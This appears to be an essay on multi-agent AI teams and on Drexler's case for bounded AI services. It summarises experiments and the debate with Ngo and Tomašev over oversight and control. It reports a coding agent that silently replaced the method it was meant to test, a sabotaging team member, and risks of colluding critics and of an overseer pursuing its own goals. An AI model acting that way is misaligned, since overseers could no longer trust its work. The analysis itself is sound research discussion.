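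The job titles themselves may have no effect. Orogat and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that learn to make predictions from data. They told it that it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no title. On a set of Yelp reviews, the programs scored 41.9 out of 100 in every case. They scored 96 when the model instead received no title and a step-by-step procedure containing a human expert's knowledge. On another data set, the procedure raised the score from about 65 to about 95. The researchers ran each version only once, on an old model, and some of the Yelp programs scored 100, which is suspiciously high for predicting how many stars a reviewer gave. Still, the titles made almost no difference on any of the five data sets.

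Copies of a model can become somewhat more distinct if they keep notes. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software writes an identity and working rules for each agent, and the agent then collects lessons from practice questions in its memory. This raised one model's score on graduate-level science questions from 56.3% to 62.8%. These agents are more like trained specialists because each has notes that the others lack, but the same general model reads all the notes.

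### Telling the team who is right

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents achieve strong synergy, which means performing at least as well as their best member. Four agents first answered a question alone, then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer separately, and the majority answer counted as the team's.

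In one set of experiments the members were different models, with a separate team for each of five standard benchmarks, and each team answered 100 questions from its own benchmark. Pappu and colleagues compared the team's score, *T*, with the share of questions that at least one member got right, *B*. A team that always listened to the right member would score *B*. The gap is

gap = (*B* − *T*)/*B*

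On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at least one team member was right 47.5% of the time, but the team as a whole was right 28% of the time. The relative gap was (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or about 41%. This was the largest of the five gaps, and the smallest was 6.3%.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
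| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's abstract suggests that gaps of up to 41.1% remain even when the team knows who the expert is, but its tables give those figures for teams that did not know. The gaps are also measured from *B*, which no single member could reach because different members are right on different questions. The uninformed teams scored only one or two points below their best single model on most benchmarks, but more than ten points below it in mathematics.

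Teams told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But Pappu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the expert for each question, so a team could have matched the score in the last column by copying the expert's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, even these teams fell about 24% short of that score.

The clearest failures came in survival exercises that psychologists have long used with people. In one, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after an imaginary crash on the Moon. Its error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in NASA's ranking. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking and, working alone, had an average error of about 15. A team of four that included this agent and knew it was the expert had an error of about 25, even though the team was told to start from the expert's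 ranking and avoid compromises. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the error was only about 16, so discussion itself did little harm.

The transcripts suggest that the teams went wrong by compromising with the expert. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task and one of the two others, teams that compromised more made larger errors. These agents compromised even though they had heard the decisive facts and knew who had them, whereas the human groups in the hidden-profile experiments often never heard the decisive facts.

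Compromising between the agents' answers also gives a team some protection against sabotage. Suppose three agents rank an item fourth and one ranks it 12th, giving an average of sixth. That average is six places wrong if the lone agent is an expert who is right, but only two places wrong if it is a saboteur and the other three are right. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, it did little damage.

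Pappu and colleagues contrast their agents with people, who reliably match an expert once they know who it is. The findings about people come from earlier studies, and Pappu and colleagues did not put people through the same procedure. The survival exercises used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the strongest models in the benchmark teams, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also out of date. The researchers suspect that the agents compromise because developers train models to be agreeable, but they did not test this. If they are right, different training could remove much of the problem.

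### More attempts or better organization?

Other experiments keep the model the same and vary the structure of the team. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They gave every arrangement the same total budget, so each team member had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

In financial analysis, the best team structure had an orchestrator and raised the average score by 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. Several agents can look up news and company filings at the same time, as in the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues imagined. In a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three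 different agents, although only the crafting needed doing. Simon's idea of near-decomposability would predict this contrast, because the financial questions split into parts and the crafting does not.

On the financial task, agents that worked separately still beat the single agent by 57% when their answers were joined together without being integrated. So separate searches alone were enough to produce about 70% of the best team's improvement, and coordination supplied the rest.

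Checking by an orchestrator helped contain errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes caused about 17 times as much extra work in teams with no communication as they did for a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in teams with an orchestrator. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Teams tended to become a disadvantage once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. Stronger models may therefore need teams less, at least for tasks of this size.

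Separate attempts matter in scientific work too. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents five rows of data and asked for the formula behind them. Each team could call its model 50 times. Ten agents who worked separately, with five attempts each, had errors about a fifth as large as those of one agent with 50 attempts, averaged on a logarithmic scale. On a typical problem, their error was only about 22% smaller. The ten agents did better than guessing the average value on only 38 of the 100 problems.

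Letting agents read one another's work did not clearly improve on this. Five agents in a ring, each reading the latest answer of the one before, had errors about twice as large as those of five agents working separately. When all five could read everything, their errors were not clearly different from those of the separate agents. The results seem to contradict Zollman's simulations, in which a ring was more reliable than a network connecting everyone. But Zollman's simulated researchers received experimental results from two neighbours, while these agents read one colleague's proposed formula, which they could copy. The rings typically produced two different formulas per problem, while the separate agents produced eight or nine. Shi and colleagues caution that this gap in variety does not explain the difference in errors.

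In these experiments, the comparison also depended on how a team picked its final answer. When the fully connected team returned the formula that best fit the data from the whole discussion, it did slightly better than separate agents, though the difference could be due to chance. When it could choose only from the last round, its average error was more than five times that of separate agents. Most of these results come from a small, old model. With a newer one, GPT-5.6 Terra, the ring again did worse on average, but the other comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive.

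For work whose parts depend on one another, a planned division can be much better than an improvised one. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five identical agents programming jobs in 20 parts. Even a perfect team can speed up only the share of the work, *p*, that its members can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup with *n* agents as

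speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With five agents, this is about 3.6 if *p* is 0.9, but only about 1.2 if *p* is 0.2. The median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the parts in advance. It was 0.88 when the agents chose their own parts, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. These teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. Their agents overwrote one another's files or started a part before the parts it depended on existed. However, teams that chose their own parts coped better with a slow agent, because the others could pick up its unfinished work.

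The researchers had written the list of parts, the dependencies and the tests, so the better teams benefited from an interface they had not designed themselves. Adding agents also takes more computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when building web applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

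A team can manage without an orchestrator if its members can't easily damage one another's work. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used nine copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve machine-learning programs. Three analysts proposed experiments and six experimenters ran them. The agents criticized proposals on a shared forum before running them, kept a list of dead ends and formed new teams when progress stopped. On 24 biomedical tasks, their programs ranked above about 74% of human entries on average, compared with 66% for a single-agent system using the same model. That margin is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each average. The difference was more striking when both started from a program the team had already improved. The team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments.

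Gao and colleagues matched only the computing power for experiments, so some of this advantage may come from the extra discussion. The task also suited a team without a leader, because each experiment modified the best program so far and a single score showed whether the change had helped. Gao's agents could discard any change that failed to raise the score, whereas Mieczkowski's programmers had to make 20 parts fit together. But Gao's agents relied on a score that the researchers had chosen.

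The best evidence about an orchestrator's own ability comes from teams whose members differ. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split scientific questions into parts and send each part to one of several large commercial models. On one set of questions, the best large model was right 42% of the time, but at least one of three was right 74% of the time. On a mixed test of 240 questions, the small orchestrator's team got 136 right, nine more than the best large model alone. The gain is small and may be partly luck, but it suggests that an integrator can be weaker than the members it directs, as Imas and colleagues assume in their model of firms. The orchestrator still had to read and divide unfamiliar questions, which it learned to do from questions with known answers.

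### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a clear case of many small jobs adding up to a large one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. A model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

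In their system, called MAKER, each agent makes a single move. It sees the position of the discs, the previous move and a general strategy, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question, and the system accepts a move once it has *k* more votes than any other. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

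1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong move, which gives only about a 35% chance of a perfect game over a million moves. A lead of three cuts the risk to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance of a perfect game to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues' system used a lead of three and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and solved the puzzle without an error.

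The formula assumes that agents make their mistakes independently, which was nearly true. But agents that wrote unusually long or badly formatted answers were more often wrong, and they tended to fail on the same moves, so the system discarded such answers. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Each agent was a general model, but a few lines of code could do its job, as Meyerson and colleagues accept. MAKER therefore comes closer to a system of narrow components than any other AI team discussed here, and it resembles the bottom tier of de Prony's workshop. The researchers did the work of the upper tiers by deciding what counted as a step and putting the strategy into every agent's instructions. They describe automatically finding good ways to divide a task as an open question.

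Voting does not protect against a mistake in those instructions. The strategy moves the smallest disc one peg in the same direction every other turn, which works for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, agents who followed it perfectly would agree on every move and build the tower on the wrong peg. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems of this kind might solve problems on the scale of organizations and societies. That might be possible where somebody can write down the right steps, but firms like Kasper got into trouble because the steps they knew were no longer right.

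### Several voices in one model

An organized group may also exist inside a single model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that they learn to imitate a conversation between several perspectives. A model might write a solution in one passage, an objection in the next and a check of an earlier step in a third. In experiments that rewarded models only for correct answers, conversational behaviour increased. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

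If this is right, the choice between one general mind and a group of specialists is less clear-cut, because a general mind might work partly by dividing its labour. It would also help explain why a team of copies often adds little to a strong model, which may already weigh opposing arguments in its own reasoning.

But one network produces all the voices, rather than separate specialists, and each voice can draw on everything the others have written, so no information is lost between them. The written text also may not show how the model reached its answer. The finding is decent evidence that the back-and-forth of a good discussion helps reasoning, but almost no evidence that the participants could be narrow specialists.

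### Science by AI team

Research is a harder test than a benchmark, because the plan, the experiment and the paper all have to address the same idea. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, assigned six agents to successive stages of research, from finding an idea to outlining a paper, and had a coding agent run the experiments. Three of their four attempts failed. One of the failed attempts was meant to test a new way for a program to plan ahead in an uncertain environment. When the training run hit its time limit, the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler, standard one. Even if the new program worked, it no longer tested the original idea.

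Integration has to catch mismatches like this between one stage and the next. Trehan and Chopra had assigned one agent to compare results with hypotheses and another to revise the plan after a failure, but people stopped most of the failing experiments. The fourth attempt produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The models date from 2025, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems.

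Developers have since tried to build more of the checking into the system. For example, the 2026 work on experimental particle physics uses a panel of AI reviewers that imitates the internal review at ATLAS. Such a panel can read every line of an analysis, which few human reviewers have time to do. But if its members are copies of one model, they may overlook the same mistake. In a test of 10,000 moves in the Hanoi puzzle, two runs of one model never went wrong on the same move, but this may not apply to judging whether a background estimate is sound, which is a very different task.

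A much larger team's work could be harder to judge, for example if 1,000 agents searched DNA databases and reported a new kind of enzyme. The databases could be divided about as easily as the radio data that SETI at Home volunteers processed, so the agents could search a great deal of DNA with little need to integrate their work. They would need integration mostly to decide what a promising enzyme looks like and to recognize that one of the candidates was new. If people told the agents what to look for, the case would resemble MAKER, in which the researchers supplied the strategy. If the agents worked that out themselves, the science would be much more impressive, but it would be the work of generally capable agents. A full record of the instructions, and of who rejected which candidates, would show which description was closer.

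## Does the example of science support the case for bounded AI tools?

Most teams of AI agents consist of general models with limited jobs, but the best-known argument for this arrangement predates those models. In 2019 Drexler, an engineer, argued that AI would reach superhuman ability as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. With such a collection, people would have little reason to build a single agent that pursued its own goals. He used human organizations as part of his evidence.

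### From firms to AI services

The part of the argument that rests on organizations has four premises:

1. Superhuman competence already exists, in organizations whose members have different knowledge and do different jobs.
2. Knowledge and work divide into blocks with few connections between them.
3. Coordinating the blocks is a further service, which needs only a little of the knowledge inside them.
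4. A system can match each task to a service that can do it, and where no service fits, other services can build one.

Drexler concludes that a well-integrated collection of services that can keep extending itself is a general artificial intelligence, even if no single agent runs all of it.

Premise 2 draws on how people learn. A chemist and an accountant can train at the same time in different buildings because neither subject depends much on the other, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. For premise 3, Drexler gives the example of a chemical-processing plant. Its manager needs some of what the chemists, engineers and accountants know, but most information stays inside each specialty, as heat mostly stays inside Simon's well-insulated rooms.

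Drexler also found a division of labour inside a single AI system. A network for translating languages contained thousands of small networks, all built alike, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the small networks came to specialize in particular features of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. Each is far narrower than any human specialist, yet together they produce a broad skill. But training adjusted the managing component and the small networks together, using a huge number of sentences with known translations, and engineers on a spacecraft project have no such supply of past attempts to learn from.

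### Finding the right service for a task

The matching in premise 4 could use a technique that is common in AI. A trained network represents each task and each service as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. The system then compares the directions in which two vectors *a* and *b* point:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for images, language and chemistry, and a user wants a German chemistry paper translated into English. The network represents this task as (0, 0.8, 0.6).

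| Service | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Photo labeller | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Molecule predictor | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| General translator | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Chemistry translator | (0, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 |

The system picks the chemistry translator if there is one. Otherwise the best match is 0.80, and a system that requires at least 0.9 treats the task as a gap and passes it to a service that builds services. That service might train the general translator further on chemistry texts. Real systems learn their vectors from data, and each vector has tens to thousands of numbers. They can also search quickly. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

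This is a good way to find a service, but it does less to make the results fit together. The Mars Climate Orbiter's ground program and the navigators' software would both have matched their tasks almost perfectly, because each did the right kind of calculation. The vectors could also represent units of measurement, but only if units had mattered in the network's training examples. The search also begins only after somebody has stated a task.

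### Broad knowledge in a bounded job

Drexler allows services to have broad knowledge. His main example of a strictly limited task is machine translation, which takes in text and produces text. Translating well may require knowledge of sport, molecular biology and human motives. He argues that this knowledge does not widen the task, because developers train the system only to translate. Developers can also limit a system by restricting its knowledge, but some tasks require integrated knowledge of the human world.

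If the services can have broad understanding, Drexler needs the example of science to show only that a system can work without a central agent that pursues open-ended goals, not claim (c), that no part is generally intelligent. For example, a translator that notices an impossible temperature in the German paper and adds a note about it is using broad understanding in a bounded role.

More recent proposals for bounded AI make a similar allowance. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sees the main danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would allow systems that lack at least one of these. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own to act on. Either proposal could include an integrator that knows about propellant, orbits and radio links and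 warns a person when two subsystems conflict. Neither requires narrow specialists to produce general ability together, so the evidence from ATLAS and Apollo matters little to either.

### Ngo's reply

In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Richard Ngo presents the main objection as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

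Ngo agrees with much of Drexler's picture. He expects AI services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as they do. He also thinks a superintelligence made up of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one, but he doubts whether the services could compete.

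One reason is that many complex tasks do not divide easily. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. This impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the reply.

Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules. One could call each lobe of the brain a service, but the combination would still be as unsafe as any other general mind. Drexler's services, by contrast, have to perform specific, known tasks. Ngo expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to do better, because people aren't clever enough to design the best ones. The translation network with thousands of small specialists supports him, since it learned its own division of labour, and Drexler himself calls the resulting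 specialties peculiar.

People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities into one system, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Drexler's own evidence again supports Ngo's view. A single Google network, no larger than a network for one language pair, translated between 12 pairs nearly as well as the best single-pair networks.

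Ngo argues that the overseer, the part that combines the other modules, would need a broad understanding of the world to combine them for a new task. To carry out complex plans, it would probably also need training on very long tasks, and that training would make it hard to keep bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other modules to pursue them. Competition adds to the danger. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive, and the owners may tell the combined system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

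### Dividing the overseer

Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree only about how well such an overseer could compete. Drexler gives essentially this answer in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, and takes it from human institutions. In those institutions, planning teams suggest alternatives, decision-makers choose, operating units carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the planners can revise. In the AI version, several models compete to propose and criticize plans, people choose with advice from AI, specialized systems do the work, and others assess the results.

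Suppose this arrangement had been used to plan the cooling of the ATLAS inner detector. A planning model proposes binary ice because it carries heat away very well. A critic confirms the cooling figures, and the person in charge approves. Two years later, a monitor reports a water leak in the neighbouring equipment. To prevent this, at least one critic has to check what a leak would do to equipment the proposal doesn't mention. Dividing oversight among several parts can therefore limit how much any one part controls, and for how long, but some part still needs broad understanding.

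The critics also have to make different mistakes. If three critics each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they share a blind spot. Drexler relies on diverse training and opposed roles to stop the components from colluding, and the same diversity would help prevent shared blind spots. The planners must also explain their plans to the critics, who will otherwise have little to examine. If the time and computing power this takes outweigh the benefit of preventing mistakes, firms will prefer the unified agent, as Ngo expects.

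Judging plans also seems to be harder for current models than carrying them out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They asked the models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Like choosing between plans, these tasks have no automatic check for success. For now, that favours leaving the choice between plans to people, as Drexler proposes.

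### What general-purpose models changed

When Drexler wrote his report, separate networks recognized faces, classified images and played Go. He expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Developers now usually train one large model on a very broad range of material and adapt it to many jobs through further training or instructions alone.

The reason is largely cost. Suppose each service costs $10 million to build from scratch, while a general model costs $500 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each service. A hundred separate services would cost $1 billion, while the general model and a hundred adaptations would cost $600 million. The general model becomes cheaper overall at the 56th service, and each service after that saves another $9 million.

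This makes premise 4 much more plausible, because filling a gap no longer means starting again. But the services now inherit general abilities from the same model, so all of them, including the critics that are supposed to find flaws, may also inherit the same flaws.

Specialization is still useful because large models cost more to run. A firm that needs a million translations a day may train a small model only to translate. A planner that deals with whatever goes wrong has no single fixed task that a small model could be trained for, so its owner has more reason to pay for a general model. If so, cost will lead firms to use narrow components for routine work and general ones for integration, much as de Prony divided work between his calculators and mathematicians.

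Drexler has accepted that general models may make unitary agents easier to build than he had thought, but he sees their breadth as an advantage for bounded services, because a model that can do many things is easy to fit to one role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that systems with many components have become dominant, and that developers use "agentic" workflows to organize particular tasks. This is a fair description of much current practice, but it moves the argument to the other half of Ngo's dilemma, the difficulty of making powerful services safe. A general model deployed as a hotel agent still has all its other abilities. Drexler replies that developers train models to perform tasks, not to survive, and that a model which stops learning once it is in use will stay stable. He accepts that deceptive models and models that game their training are real risks, but thinks engineering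 and governance can deal with them.

### One comparison, two lessons

Drexler welcomes general ability in a group of agents, whereas Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a risk. Their patchwork AGI could emerge from agents that different companies built for different purposes, without anyone deciding to create it. A better orchestrator, for instance, might suddenly make an existing network far more capable. A laboratory that tested each agent alone could miss the change, so Tomašev and colleagues would watch for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many kinds of task.

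They also propose making some integration deliberately harder. Agents that run code would have to request data from the agents with access to it through a slow, monitored gateway, which would keep the two abilities apart. Tomašev and colleagues see a possible advantage in a patchwork because people may find it easier to regulate the exchanges between agents than the reasoning inside a single opaque system.

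Part of their case is out of date. As evidence that individual agents cannot complete long tasks, they cite a time horizon of less than three hours for most models on software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

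These figures matter for integration because METR's long tasks are hard to divide. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Single agents are therefore improving quickly at the kind of work that Ngo thought would be hard to divide, which makes it less likely that general ability will appear in groups before it appears in individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument still holds, since businesses will still use cheaper specialized agents where those are good enough.

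In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are more hopeful about groups. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as those that followed language and writing, came from new ways of organizing minds, and that the next will too. They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives each copy part of the problem and combines the results. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

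One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy. They call the accounting system functionally more intelligent than he was. The scribe illustrates claim (a), that no one knows the whole, well. But if a granary reported more grain than it could hold, he could have seen that something was wrong.

Evans and colleagues also compare agents to the people in a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. One competent judge can replace another, but any judge has to follow unfamiliar arguments and sometimes decide a case that no rule anticipated, so the role depends on what kind of mind fills it. Evans and colleagues seem to accept this, because they expect the next leap to come from multitudes of "socially intelligent minds", most of them artificial. They would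 replace one general mind with many, rather than with narrow tools.

### The four premises and the human record

Premise 1 is true, and the failures of the Europa rocket showed that the competence comes partly from the organization itself. But applying the premise to narrow AI requires assuming that this competence would remain if much simpler parts replaced the people. De Prony's workshop came closest to trying this, but it still employed mathematicians.

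Premise 2 holds for some work and for limited periods. The genome laboratories could read separate stretches of DNA for years, while the first interfaces at ATLAS lasted about a year. Drexler applies the premise mainly to day-to-day tasks, which is sensible because people have usually settled how the parts connect before they start such tasks. But even when there are few connections, one of them can still do serious damage, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

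The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. A small orchestrator has directed larger AI models with some success, but aircraft engine makers still need expert knowledge of the parts they buy. A coordinator may be able to assign tasks while knowing little about them, but usually needs some knowledge of two results to notice that they conflict. Drexler cites spacecraft that reach the Moon as the work of an institution in which no one understands everything and no unified agent is in control. Apollo divided some of its oversight, as Drexler recommends, but one office had authority over the whole programme, and members of its change board could follow arguments from outside their own subjects.

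The comparison with human organizations is weakest at premise 4. A firm fills a gap by hiring or training somebody, who brings general intelligence to the new job. The company that wrote software for Collins and his colleagues was more like a bounded service, and Collins's group eventually hired its own programmer. Somebody must also recognize the gap. The Human Genome Project had already assigned two teams to assemble its draft, so formally there was no gap for Jim Kent to fill.

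Even if all four premises hold, scientists have interests that bounded tools lack. The ATLAS physicists who objected to binary ice had their own equipment to protect, so nobody had to assign them to worry about it. A designer using tools without such interests has to assign a component to raise objections and decide how much of the system it should examine. A component that examines only the cooling system will miss the danger to neighbouring equipment, while one that examines the whole detector needs much of the understanding that Ngo expects of an overseer.
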